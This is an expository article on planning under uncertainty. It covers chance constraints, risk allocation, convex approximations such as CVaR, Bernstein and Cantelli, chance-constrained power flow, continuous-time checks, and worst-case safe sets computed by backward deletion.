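# Chance constraints, conservative models and worst-case safe sets in planning under uncertainty

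## What does it mean for a plan to be safe when outcomes are uncertain?

Planning under uncertainty means choosing actions for a system whose future nobody can predict exactly. A warehouse robot must get down a corridor without touching the walls, even though its wheels slip. A grid operator must run enough generators to meet tomorrow's peak demand without knowing what that demand will be or how much power the wind farms will produce. Spacecraft designers fix a thrust schedule long before launch, but engines never deliver exactly the commanded thrust. Each of these systems has limits it must stay within, and the people who run it want a guarantee that it will.

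Control engineers and operations researchers (who study decision-making in industry and logistics) define a safety guarantee in two main ways. A plan can guarantee that the system stays within its limits for every outcome in a stated range, or that it does so with at least a stated probability. These guarantees require different knowledge of the world, and a plan can meet one and fail the other.

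### States, inputs and disturbances

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the standard description of a system that moves in discrete time steps:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

The state x(t) describes the system at step t, for example by its position, speed or battery charge. The planner chooses the input u(t). The disturbance w(t) is everything else that affects the next state, such as gusts and slipping wheels. Schoellig and colleagues also include the model's own error in w, so if f is slightly wrong, the difference between its prediction and the actual next state counts as a disturbance.

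The two kinds of guarantee rest on different assumptions about w. One is that w(t) always lies in a bounded set W, the disturbance set, with no claim about which values in W are likely. The other is that w(t) follows a probability distribution.

The allowed region, A, is the set of states that break no limit. The horizon, T, is the number of steps over which the limits matter, though some guarantees run for ever. A state can be in the allowed region without being safe. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall two metres away has broken no limit yet, but no input can prevent a crash. For this reason, Schoellig and colleagues separate the states that satisfy the constraints from the smaller sets in which a policy can hold the system for all future time. The term "safe set" is best kept for the smaller kind, a part of the allowed region in which some policy can keep the system for ever, against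 every disturbance in W. Later work on how to find such sets depends on this distinction, but many papers blur it. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "safe set" for what is here called the allowed region.

A fixed plan is a list of inputs u(0), …, u(T−1) that the planner chooses before the start. A policy is a rule, u(t) = π(x(t)), that chooses each input based on the state the system has reached. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) sorts decision rules by how much information they use, from constants, through rules that use every observation made so far, to "clairvoyant" rules that also use future random values. Nobody can use a clairvoyant rule in practice, but it helps in working out the value of better information.

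### A robot between two walls

One small example is enough to compare most of the methods. A robot drives along the middle of a corridor, and e(t) is its sideways distance from the centre line in metres. If nothing corrected it, each push would simply add to the last: e(t+1) = e(t) + u(t) + w(t). The robot measures its error at every step and steers half of it away, so u(t) = −0.5 e(t), and therefore

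e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + w(t), with e(0) = 0.

The pushes w(t) are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m. The walls are at ±0.5 m, so the allowed region is −0.5 ≤ e ≤ 0.5. The trip takes T = 100 steps.

Under a fixed plan with all inputs at zero, the pushes accumulate, and by step 100 the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 m, twice the distance to the wall. Under the policy, which reacts to deviations, a push of 0.1 m leaves an error of 0.05 m after one step and 0.025 m after two, and its effect soon becomes negligible. We therefore can't say whether the robot is safe until we specify its policy. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) uses the same construction for linear systems with many dimensions. It combines a planned path with a correction proportional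 to the deviation from that path, using a matrix in place of the 0.5.

### The two requirements

The worst-case requirement, in symbols, is

x(t) ∈ A for all t = 1, …, T, for every sequence w(0), …, w(T−1) with each w(t) in W.

The probabilistic one is a chance constraint:

P( x(t) ∈ A for all t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ε is the allowed probability of violation over the horizon. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, give 0.05 or less as a typical choice. Their survey includes a grid operator's constraint, which caps the probability that available generation falls short of peak demand. Spacecraft designers often want a much smaller ε. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a 99.9% probability of avoiding an obstacle.

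The worst-case requirement uses no probabilities and assumes only that the disturbance w stays inside the set W. A disturbance in W that occurs once a century counts as much as one that occurs every minute, and the guarantee doesn't apply if w leaves W. A chance constraint weighs disturbances by how likely they are, so its guarantee is only as accurate as the probability distribution it assumes.

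A normal distribution has no largest value, so the robot has no worst-case push to plan for. A planner who wants a worst-case guarantee must first choose a cut-off for the pushes, and the problem doesn't supply one. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) gives this as a general reason why worst-case methods are hard to apply to normal disturbances. Worst-case planning can be difficult even when disturbances are bounded. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, observe that guarding against every case can still leave a very cautious policy, or none. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe the chance constraint as a compromise with the worst-case requirement, which "could be too costly or even impossible" to meet.

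The probability 1 − ε describes the whole trip as seen from the start. After an unlucky first half, the robot's chance of finishing safely may be well below 1 − ε. Wang and Gros stress in their 2021 paper that this does not violate the original guarantee.

The constraint also lets a policy that minimises expected cost use ε for deliberate violations, not just for bad luck. Schmid and colleagues show this with a one-step problem that has two inputs. The first has zero cost and certainly breaks the limit; the second has a cost of 1 and keeps the limit half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost picks each input with probability one half. This gives exactly a 25% probability of safety, even though always choosing the second input would give 50%.

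Whether it is acceptable to trade safety for lower cost depends on what a violation is. If it means an office at 26 °C instead of 23 °C, trading a little comfort for money is reasonable. If it means a crashed airliner, the fuel saved by crashing should not count as a benefit. Schmid and colleagues propose minimising the cost of the safe trajectories only. They compared this objective with the standard one in 1,000 simulated runs of a delivery robot that had to arrive safely with probability 0.6. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, careful route, so its successful trips cost 21.8 on average, compared with 19.7 under the new objective.

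### Where chance constraints came from

Chance constraints grew out of dissatisfaction with a worst-case model. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) deals with scheduling heating oil production; Symonds worked at Esso Standard Oil. Demand depends on the weather, and the schedule had to account for storage limits, minimum supplies and the split of production between refineries.

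In their 1972 review, Charnes and colleagues recalled that the first model had been a game against nature, with the weather as the opponent. The worst-case solution credited the weather with a "clairvoyant malevolence" that did not seem to fit it. The company's policy of supplying all demand was also impossible to keep in every case, because some weather would produce more demand than the company could meet. This had already happened several times. The company meant to keep the policy almost all the time, and the chance constraint was a way to write down such a rule.

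Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, made this into a general method for planning over time. Its solutions are decision rules that respond to events as they happen. The method first finds the best probability distributions for the decisions, then looks for rules of a prescribed form that come as close to those distributions as possible.

### One step or the whole trip

An individual chance constraint bounds the probability of breaking one limit at one step. A joint chance constraint bounds the probability of breaking any limit at any step up to the horizon. With δ for the violation probability allowed per step, the difference looks like this:

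- Individual: at each of 100 steps, the probability of a violation is δ = 1%.
- Joint: if the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Independence is an assumption, and without it we can infer little from the per-step violation rate about how many trips include a violation. If the violations all fall on the same few trips, 99% of trips have none. If they are spread out so that each trip has exactly one, every trip includes a violation, even though the individual constraints still hold at all 100 steps. The robot's case lies between these extremes. Half of each error carries over into the next, so an error that puts the robot close to the wall at one step makes another such error more likely at the next.

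When the dependence between steps is unknown, adding up the per-step probabilities still gives an upper bound on the trip-wide risk, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances (Boole's inequality). So ε ≤ Tδ, and δ = 0.01% guarantees a trip-wide limit of 1% over 100 steps. Wang and Gros warn in the 2021 paper that for long missions this pushes the per-step requirement so close to certainty that it becomes a hard constraint.

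Under a joint constraint, a policy may also need information about the past. Once the robot has touched a wall, the trip is a failure whatever happens next, so further contact makes no difference to the constraint. The best input at a given position may therefore depend on whether the robot has already touched a wall. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that the best policy can be "non-Markovian", meaning that the current state is not enough to determine it. The constraint itself requires only one addition to the state, a yes-or-no variable that records whether a violation has occurred.

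Miller and Wagner (1965) studied the mathematics of joint constraints in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, in the decade after the heating-oil work. The word "joint" has since taken on several meanings. Küçükyavuz and Jiang call a constraint joint whenever it covers more than one inequality, with no reference to time. Wang and Gros, in the 2022 paper, found authors using the word for all the limits at a single step, over a whole mission, or over a planning window shorter than the mission, so they wrote "stage-wise" and "mission-wide" instead. The whole-mission sense matters for most questions of safety, and "joint" has that sense from here on. For the robot, a joint constraint covers 200 limits, two walls at each of 100 steps.

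### Two meanings of "conservative"

Planners often have to approximate, because checking a chance constraint exactly may require an integral over all possible trips, and finding the best policy against a worst case may also be intractable. They want the approximation to be conservative, a word with two technical meanings that are easy to confuse.

For Nemirovski and Shapiro it describes a constraint. A conservative approximation is an easier constraint whose every solution also satisfies the original one. The set of plans that the planner accepts gets smaller. As an example, take the rule "accept only policies that keep the robot within ±0.4 m with probability 1 − ε". Any policy that passes also keeps the robot within ±0.5 m with at least that probability. Some perfectly good policies fail the test, and that is the price. (Approximations based on random samples do not have this property automatically: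 a plan that works for every sampled disturbance can still violate the original constraint.)

The other meaning applies to a model of the world, where the planner enlarges the set of things that can happen. If the true disturbances form an awkward shape, the planner can enclose it in a box and plan for everything in the box. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* describes such outer approximations as the usual approach to worst-case problems that nobody can solve exactly. The probabilistic counterpart is a model in which the probability of a violation is never lower than the true probability. For the robot, using a standard deviation of 0.15 m instead of 0.1 m would be enough, since it makes every possible error 50% larger.

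Shrinking the set of accepted plans and enlarging the set of modelled behaviours both err on the side of caution. In the worst-case setting, a plan is acceptable if every behaviour that can follow from it stays in the allowed region. Let B be the behaviours that the real system can show under the plan, and let B′ be a larger set that contains B. If everything in B′ stays in the allowed region, so does everything in B. Any plan that passes under the larger model would therefore pass under the true one, and the larger model accepts the same plans or fewer. Similarly, if the model's violation probability is at least the true one and is below ε, the true probability is also below ε. In both cases the planner may reject a good plan but will not accept a bad one. A crude enough approximation rejects every plan, which is the usual complaint when people call a method "too conservative".

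A conservative model can overstate the disturbances, for example by making the wind stronger than it really is, but it must not overstate how hard the robot can steer. Otherwise the plan will rely on corrections that the real robot cannot make.

A conservative constraint is also no substitute for a conservative model. Nemirovski and Shapiro's definition compares two constraints under the same model of the uncertainty, and the comparison holds even if that model is wrong. If polishing the floor doubles the robot's pushes but the planner still models them as 0.1 m, a policy can pass the ±0.4 m test under that model and break the ±0.5 m limit far more often than ε allows.

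## How does a planner compute with a limit on the probability of violation?

Checking a chance constraint exactly can require integrating over every possible trajectory, and a planner has to do this for many candidate plans. For a single linear limit on a normally distributed state, the integral reduces to a simple formula. Most practical methods either reduce the problem to this case or replace the constraint with a stricter one that is easier to compute.

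### One linear limit and a normal state

Suppose the state x at some step is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each component and the covariance of each pair. The limit is a·x ≤ b. For the robot's right-hand wall, x is the sideways error e, a = 1 and b = 0.5. With only one limit at one step, the probability of violating it can be as high as ε.

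A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself normal, so a·x has mean a·μ and variance aᵀΣa. Therefore

P(a·x ≤ b) = Φ( (b − a·μ) / √(aᵀΣa) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is at least 1 − ε exactly when

a·μ + z √(aᵀΣa) ≤ b, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

The mean must stay at least z standard deviations away from the limit, where z is 1.645 for ε = 5% and 3.09 for ε = 0.1%. This condition is equivalent to the chance constraint. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the result to a 1963 paper by Kataoka.

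Along a plan, the planner needs Σ at every step. Take a linear system x(t+1) = F x(t) + G u(t) + w(t), with known matrices F and G and independent normal disturbances with mean zero and covariance Q. The policy corrects a planned input ū(t) in proportion to the deviation from the planned path: u(t) = ū(t) + K(x(t) − μ(t)). Subtracting the planned path from the state makes ū cancel, and what remains is

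μ(t+1) = F μ(t) + G ū(t)

Σ(t+1) = (F + GK) Σ(t) (F + GK)ᵀ + Q.

The planned inputs affect only the mean, so a planner that has fixed K can compute every margin before it starts looking for a path. It can then move the limits inward by those margins, which is called constraint tightening, and plan as if there were no uncertainty.

For the robot, F + GK is 0.5, so a quarter of the variance carries over to the next step, and each push adds 0.01. The variance is 0.0100, 0.0125 and 0.0131 over the first three steps and settles at 0.0133, a standard deviation of 0.115 m. If the planner allows a 1% probability of violation for each wall at each step, the margin is 2.33 × 0.115 ≈ 0.27 m, and the planned path can deviate up to 0.23 m from the centre line. Without the correction (K = 0), the margin is wider than half the corridor from the fifth step on, so no path satisfies the constraint.

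When a decision multiplies the uncertain quantity, the margin depends on the decision, because the decision also changes the standard deviation. The square root then stays in the optimisation as a second-order cone constraint. For ε up to one half, this constraint is convex, meaning that the average of any two acceptable decisions is also acceptable, and solvers handle such problems well. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* give the example of an investor who spreads money over ten assets with normally distributed returns. The portfolio with the highest expected return, 10.66%, has a 20.3% probability of losing money. Capping that probability at 5% lowers the expected return to 7.51%. Splitting the money equally is worse than the capped portfolio on both measures, with an expected return of 3.41% and an 18.9% probability of loss.

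### Dividing the risk over a trip

The formula covers one limit at a time, but the robot's joint constraint has 200. By Boole's inequality, the probability of violating at least one limit is no more than the sum of the probabilities of violating each. The planner can therefore assign each limit an allowance δᵢ, equal or not, as long as the allowances add up to no more than ε. For ε = 1%, an equal split gives each limit 0.005%.

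Cutting the allowance for each limit from 1% to 0.005% raises z only from 2.33 to 3.89, because the tails of a normal distribution fall off so fast. The margin becomes 0.45 m, which still leaves 0.05 m of freedom on either side of the centre line. If the robot plans to stay exactly on the line, the wall is 4.33 standard deviations away, so the probabilities of violating the 200 limits add up to about 0.15%.

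Splitting ε equally among the limits wastes risk on those the plan never comes near. Ono, Williams and Blackmore, in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), instead allot more of ε to the limits where it improves the plan most, a method they call risk allocation. They credit Prékopa with the underlying decomposition and a 2008 paper by Ono and Williams with the idea of allocating risk.

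Suppose a pillar narrows the robot's corridor on one side at one step. The planner gives that limit half the budget, 0.5%, and divides the rest among the other 199 limits. The margin at the pillar drops from 0.45 m to 0.30 m, and the other margins grow by about 2 cm. If K is fixed, a solver can find the best allocation and the best path together, since z is convex in δ when δ is below one half. Geng and Xie write that good allocations are usually difficult to find, which is fair for chance constraints in general, where no such formula links the allowance to the margin.

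Boole's inequality counts a trip twice if it breaks two limits. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) attributes the conservatism of its baseline in drone and driving problems, a risk-allocation planner, to this neglect of correlation. The overcount is larger when errors last longer. Our robot halves its error at every step, so once past a wall it has only about a 1% chance of still being past it one step later, and Boole's sum is almost exact. A robot that corrected only a twentieth of its error at each step would stay past the wall for many steps, and the sum would count the same excursion at each one. Sharper bounds include those of Hunter, Kwerel and Kounias, which *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) lists as future work. Hunter's bound, for example, subtracts the probability that a trip breaks both limits in chosen pairs.

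### Obstacles and other sources of hardness

A robot must satisfy all of a corridor's limits to stay inside it, but it can avoid a box by satisfying at least one of four conditions: being left of the box, right of it, in front of it or behind it. This makes the set of safe paths nonconvex, because a path to the left and a path to the right can both avoid the box while their average runs through it.

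The usual remedy is to let the planner choose a face of each obstacle at each step. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes the standard encoding, which gives each face a 0-or-1 variable. Setting the variable to 1 adds a huge constant to that face's limit, so that the limit always holds. At least one variable per obstacle must be 0, so at least one face's original limit still applies. Solvers for such mixed-integer problems work well in practice up to a certain problem size, but one four-sided box over 100 steps already allows 4¹⁰⁰ combinations of faces.

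A planner doesn't have to divide the allowed risk among the faces of a box, because the robot is outside the box if it is beyond any one face. If it is beyond the left face with probability 99.9%, it is outside the box with at least that probability. *A Real-Time Approach for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamic Obstacles* (2020) therefore divides the risk only over steps and obstacles, whereas earlier work also divided it over faces. With an equal split, this multiplies each allowance by the number of faces.

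Planning in traffic has to handle awkward vehicle shapes and uncertainty that is far from Gaussian. In *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) plan for a truck and trailer, which together have a non-convex outline. Enclosing them in a simpler convex shape would rule out the small gaps that the truck has to fit through. Another driver chooses from a short list of decisions, and the planner represents the possible sequences as a tree. Since a full tree grows exponentially with the planning horizon, they let the other driver make a new decision at only a few of its nodes.

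Even purely linear limits can give a non-convex problem once there is more than one of them. Küçükyavuz and Jiang's survey has a small example with two decisions, x₁ and x₂, and two limits that must hold together with probability 60%:

2x₁ − x₂ ≥ ω₁ and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ ω₂,

where the pair (ω₁, ω₂) takes one of nine values with known probabilities. From Küçükyavuz and Jiang's table one can work out that the plan (0.55, 0.35) meets both limits with probability 66%, and the plan (0.5, 0.5) with 70%. The plan halfway between them manages only 46%. A solver that improves its plan by small steps can get stuck on one side of such a gap with no sign that something better lies on the other.

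Geng and Xie separate two difficulties, computing the probability of violation and searching a non-convex set, and either can occur alone. For the first, Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result of Khachiyan's about a single linear limit whose coefficients are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The acceptable plans form a convex set when ε is below one half, but no algorithm can compute the violation probability to high accuracy in time polynomial in the number of coefficients and of digits unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Geng and Xie report that chance-constrained problems in general are strongly NP-hard, and that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective value within any constant factor of the best. These results are about the worst instances, and the problem for a particular robot or grid may be much easier.

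In the 1970s, András Prékopa showed that the set of plans satisfying a chance constraint can still be convex for a large family of distributions, those with log-concave densities. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. Normal and exponential densities have this property, as does a uniform density on a convex set. Suppose the disturbances have a log-concave density, and the combinations of plan and disturbance that keep every limit form a convex set. The probability of keeping all the limits is then an integral of a log-concave function over the disturbances, and Prékopa proved that such an integral is log-concave in the plan. The plans for which this probability is at least 1 − ε therefore form a convex set.

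The robot in its corridor meets both conditions with all 200 limits taken jointly, so the planner doesn't need Boole's inequality. The nine-valued distribution above violates the first condition, and an obstacle violates the second. Prékopa's theorem doesn't give the value of the integral, which has 100 dimensions for the robot. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of convexity and an easily computed probability a "rare commodity". Geng and Xie know of only one case that has both, a single linear limit with normal uncertainty.

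### Replacing the step function

When a planner can't compute the exact constraint, it can use a conservative approximation. Nemirovski and Shapiro give a method for constructing convex ones. Let Z be the amount by which the outcome exceeds a limit, so that Z > 0 means a violation. For a linear limit a·x ≤ b, Z = a·x − b. The probability of violation is the expected value of a step function that equals 0 when Z ≤ 0 and 1 when Z > 0. The step makes the constraint non-convex.

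In its place they put a convex function ψ that is never negative, never decreases, equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 above zero. Such a function lies on or above the step everywhere, and stretching it sideways by a factor c > 0 doesn't change that. So

P(Z > 0) ≤ E[ψ(Z/c)],

and a plan that satisfies E[ψ(Z/c)] ≤ ε for some c also satisfies the chance constraint. Multiplying both sides by c gives c·E[ψ(Z/c)] ≤ cε. If Z is convex in the plan, this condition is convex in the plan and c together, and the solver can pick the best c as it goes. An earlier version by Pintér needed a value for the scale in advance.

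The lower the curve, the tighter the bound. A convex curve lies above its tangent, so any ψ with slope k at zero lies above max(0, 1 + ky), and c can absorb the slope. The tightest choice is therefore ψ(y) = max(0, 1 + y), which turns the condition into E[max(0, Z + c)] ≤ cε. Dividing by ε and writing τ for −c gives

min over τ of { τ + E[max(0, Z − τ)] / ε } ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of Z, a measure Rockafellar and Uryasev brought to this use from finance. For a continuous distribution, it is the average of Z over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. With ε = 5%, the plan must satisfy the limit on average over its worst 5% of outcomes. Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR therefore depends on how large the violations are. For a normal Z with mean m and standard deviation s, the condition becomes m + s φ(z)/ε ≤ 0, where φ is the standard normal density.

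CVaR has a practical drawback. Even when Z is a simple sum of independent variables, there may be no efficient way to compute the expectation. For sums, the exponential ψ(y) = eʸ works better, because the expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations. It gives the Bernstein approximation:

c·log E[exp(Z/c)] + c·log(1/ε) ≤ 0 for some c > 0.

For a normal Z, the first term is m + s²/(2c). The best scale is c = s/√(2 log(1/ε)), and the condition becomes m + s√(2 log(1/ε)) ≤ 0. A similar formula holds when the shape of the distribution is unknown, provided the disturbances are independent with mean zero and each stays within a known range. The same factor √(2 log(1/ε)) is then enough, applied to the half-widths of the ranges instead of the standard deviations.

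A planner that has only the mean and the variance can use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of exceeding the mean by at least k standard deviations at 1/(1 + k²). To keep this bound at ε, the margin must be √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations. The same recipe gives this result with the parabola (1 + y)² in place of ψ. Although the parabola rises again on the far left, it still lies above the step.

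These are the four margins, in standard deviations. The CVaR and Bernstein margins are for a normal distribution. The last row is the robot's allowance for each limit when it divides 1% equally among 200 limits.

| Allowed violation probability | Exact normal | CVaR | Bernstein | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 2.06 | 2.45 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 3.72 | 31.6 |
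| 0.00005 | 3.89 | 4.12 | 4.45 | 141 |

The values in the first three columns stay close, and the gap between them narrows as ε shrinks, but it can still determine whether a policy passes. The robot's walls are 4.33 standard deviations from the centre line. For a trip with a 1% risk limit, its policy therefore passes the exact and CVaR tests but fails the Bernstein test, even though its true risk is at most 0.15%.

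The Cantelli column gives the smallest margin that is enough for every distribution with this mean and variance, not just the normal one. One such distribution takes a value 31.6 standard deviations above the mean with probability 0.001, and otherwise sits 0.03 standard deviations below it. A planner that knows only the mean and variance can't rule this distribution out, so its margin must allow for it. Dividing ε by 100 multiplies the Cantelli margin by about ten, while the normal margin grows only like the square root of a logarithm. Splitting risk by Boole's inequality therefore adds little to the margin under a normal distribution but is impractical here, because a margin of 141 standard deviations would keep the robot more than 16 metres from the walls.

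Planners still use Cantelli's bound when the system is nonlinear and they can compute means and variances but not distributions. *Moment State Dynamical Systems for Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Motion Planning* (2020) applies it to each obstacle at each step. Further down the table, the answer depends more on the shape of the far tail. The Stanford slides call a confidence level of 0.999 "meaningless" unless one is sure of the tails.

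They also measure how much these approximations reduce earnings on a joint constraint. The problem has five decisions and ten random linear limits, which must all hold together with probability at least 90%. A plan that replaces the random numbers with their averages earns 7.98 and keeps every limit 3% of the time. The CVaR version earns 3.60 and kept every limit in 96% of 10,000 fresh samples, so the planner gave up some earnings for six percentage points of safety beyond the requirement. A version that uses max(0, 1 + y)² in place of ψ was equally safe and earned slightly less, 3.43.

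### Wind power and overloaded lines

Electricity grids are a good test for these methods because the limits are nearly linear and there is a lot of data. Every fifteen minutes to an hour, a grid operator solves an optimal power flow problem, which sets the output of each generator at the lowest cost without overloading any transmission line. An overloaded line heats up, sags and may short-circuit and disconnect, which shifts its load onto other lines. The standard calculation uses a single wind forecast. In *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012) asked what happens to the solutions when the wind deviates from that forecast.

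In one test, four wind farms were added to a standard grid with 118 nodes. Together they met 5% of demand on average, and each farm's output had a standard deviation of 30% of its mean. The ordinary solution overloaded no line at the forecast wind, but when the wind varied, five lines exceeded their limits at least 8% of the time.

Their alternative keeps the linear policy that grids already use. When total wind output is Ω above the forecast, generator g lowers its output by αᵍΩ, and the shares αᵍ add up to one. The optimisation chooses both the shares and the planned outputs. Under the usual linear approximation of power flow, the load on each line is then a weighted sum of the wind errors. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, the load is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation that depends on the shares, so each line limit becomes a second-order cone constraint.

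Commercial solvers failed on the large cases; one ran for 3,392 seconds on a Polish grid with 2,746 nodes without finding an acceptable solution. Bienstock and colleagues replaced each cone with tangent planes. In each round, they added only the plane that the current solution violated most. Few of the constraints mattered, and the method took 30 seconds on the Polish grid and 5.5 seconds on the 2,209-node grid of the Bonneville Power Administration in the north-western United States.

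The savings from using a chance constraint can be large. On a 39-node grid, the chance-constrained plan could take 30% of its power from wind, at a cost of 264,000. The ordinary method was comparably safe only when wind was cut to 5%, which raised the cost to 1,275,020. This comparison counts wind as free and uses a rather crude way to make the ordinary method safer, so the nearly fivefold difference is best read as an illustration.

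They then simulated what happens when the normal assumption is wrong, using the Bonneville grid and a target of 2.27% per line (a margin of two standard deviations). A strongly skewed Weibull distribution raised the worst line's overload probability to 4.57%, while two heavy-tailed distributions lowered it, to 1.32% for the logistic and 1.65% for a Student's t. For a given variance, a heavy-tailed distribution often has less probability just beyond two standard deviations and more much further out, so with a target of 0.1% the same two distributions could well have raised the overload probability instead. Errors in the forecast itself had a larger effect. If the mean wind was off by 25%, the overload probability reached 15%.

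Yi, Maldonado and Subramanyam (2025), in *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation*, model the shape of the errors directly with mixtures of several normal distributions, for which a version of the exact formula still works. The standard approach fits one mixture to the errors of all wind farms at once, which requires very many parameters. Yi and colleagues instead fit separate small mixtures to the only quantities that enter the constraints, namely the total error and, for each line, the total error paired with that line's weighted sum of the errors.

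The tests of both approaches used the 118-node grid with ten wind units and a target violation probability of 5% for each limit. When the errors were normally distributed, the most frequently violated limit was violated less than 5% of the time. When the errors followed a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance, the standard fit led to violations about 20% of the time and the new fit slightly under 10%. On fifteen days of real European wind data from early 2025, the new fit again did better than the standard one, though worse than it had on the Cauchy errors. On the Polish grid with 50 wind units, the new fit led to a solution in 531 seconds, while the standard fit produced a problem with no solution in all ten runs.

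So the better method still violated the constraints about twice as often as its limit allowed under heavy tails. Its chance constraint is conservative because Yi and colleagues approximate Φ from below, but only relative to the fitted distribution, which was wrong.

Both papers constrain each line separately, so the probability that some line is overloaded can be well above the limit set for each one. They also rely on linear power flow, which only approximates a real grid. *Stochastic Security Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow Using General Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (Mohy-ud-din, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the nonlinear equations and allows non-normal errors by writing each random quantity as a series of polynomials. Its model classified more equipment failures as dangerous than a model without uncertainty did.

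### Between the time steps

All the constraints so far apply only at steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a robot's planned path can still clip the corner of an obstacle between two safe points. The uncertainty about the robot's position also changes between steps. If sensor readings arrive at fixed intervals, the uncertainty grows steadily after one reading and drops at the next, so a planner that checks the constraints only right after each reading checks them when the uncertainty is smallest.

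Mazouz, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning*, measured how much this matters. Their planner grows a tree of possible motions by trying random inputs, and each node of the tree holds a normal distribution over the robot's state. Between sensor readings, the covariance follows a differential equation, the continuous counterpart of the recursion for Σ above. Each reading shrinks the covariance by an amount given by the Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. For linear systems with normal noise, that amount doesn't depend on what the sensor reads, so the planner can compute it in advance.

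For each obstacle, the planner picks a straight line that separates the obstacle from the planned position and defines h as the distance from the mean to that line minus the margin z√(aᵀΣa). The chance constraint holds while h ≥ 0. If h starts non-negative and its rate of change never falls below −h, it can shrink towards zero but can't cross it, so the constraint holds along the whole segment. Such a function is called a barrier function. The planner checks the condition on h's rate of change at closely spaced times within each segment.

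Mazouz and colleagues allowed a violation probability of 10% at any moment. They made 100 plans in each of four maps of increasing difficulty and sampled moments between the steps. For the continuous-time plans, the rate at which the constraint held ranged from 100% on the easiest map to 91% on the hardest. For plans from the same planners with checks only at the steps, it ranged from 61% down to zero. In simulation, at least 94% of runs with the continuous-time plans reached the goal without a collision, while the rate for the other plans fell from 65% to 5%. Planning times were similar, though the continuous-time version was somewhat slower in most cases.

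These discrete planners used fairly coarse steps. A finer grid would catch more of the violations but make the searches longer. The new check also uses a grid, and it is exact only at the grid points. Between them, the possible error shrinks in proportion to the spacing.

The guarantee is also weaker than a joint constraint, because it bounds the probability of a collision at each moment rather than over the whole path. Boole's inequality can't turn one into the other, because it adds up the probabilities at each time step. Halving the time step roughly doubles the sum, although the trip is the same, and in continuous time the sum is infinite. The true probability is at most 1 and is sometimes easy to find. If a robot's error starts at zero and drifts as Brownian motion (the continuous-time version of a sum of independent normal pushes), the probability that it crosses a given wall before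 time T is exactly twice the probability that it is beyond the wall at time T.

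## What is a worst-case safe set, and how is one found?

A car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s. If its brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s², it needs at most 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the road may be wet enough to halve the grip, the car may manage only 2.5 m/s² and need 80 m. At v m/s with the worst grip, it needs v²/5 metres, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The allowed region includes every state short of the wall, but the safe set includes only those where the wall is at least v²/5 metres away. From these states, the driver can always brake to a stop before the wall and stay there.

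A driver who plans for a dry road and starts braking 40 m from the wall will hit it at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, if the grip is halved.

School physics gives the safe set of a braking car. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers compute the set numerically.

### Deleting states from the allowed region

The standard procedure goes back to Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*. It starts with the whole allowed region, S₀ = A, and repeats one step:

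S(k+1) = { x in S(k) : some permitted input u gives f(x, u, w) in S(k) for every w in W }.

The first round deletes the states from which the disturbance can force a violation in one step, whatever the planner does. The second round deletes the states from which the disturbance can force the system into a state deleted in the first, and so on. After k rounds, the remaining states are exactly those from which some policy can keep the system within its limits for k steps.

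If a round deletes nothing, the remaining set is safe, because each of its states has an input that keeps the next state in the set. It is also the largest safe set, because the procedure never deletes a state that belongs to a safe set. There is only one largest safe set, because the union of two safe sets is also safe (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016, *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*).

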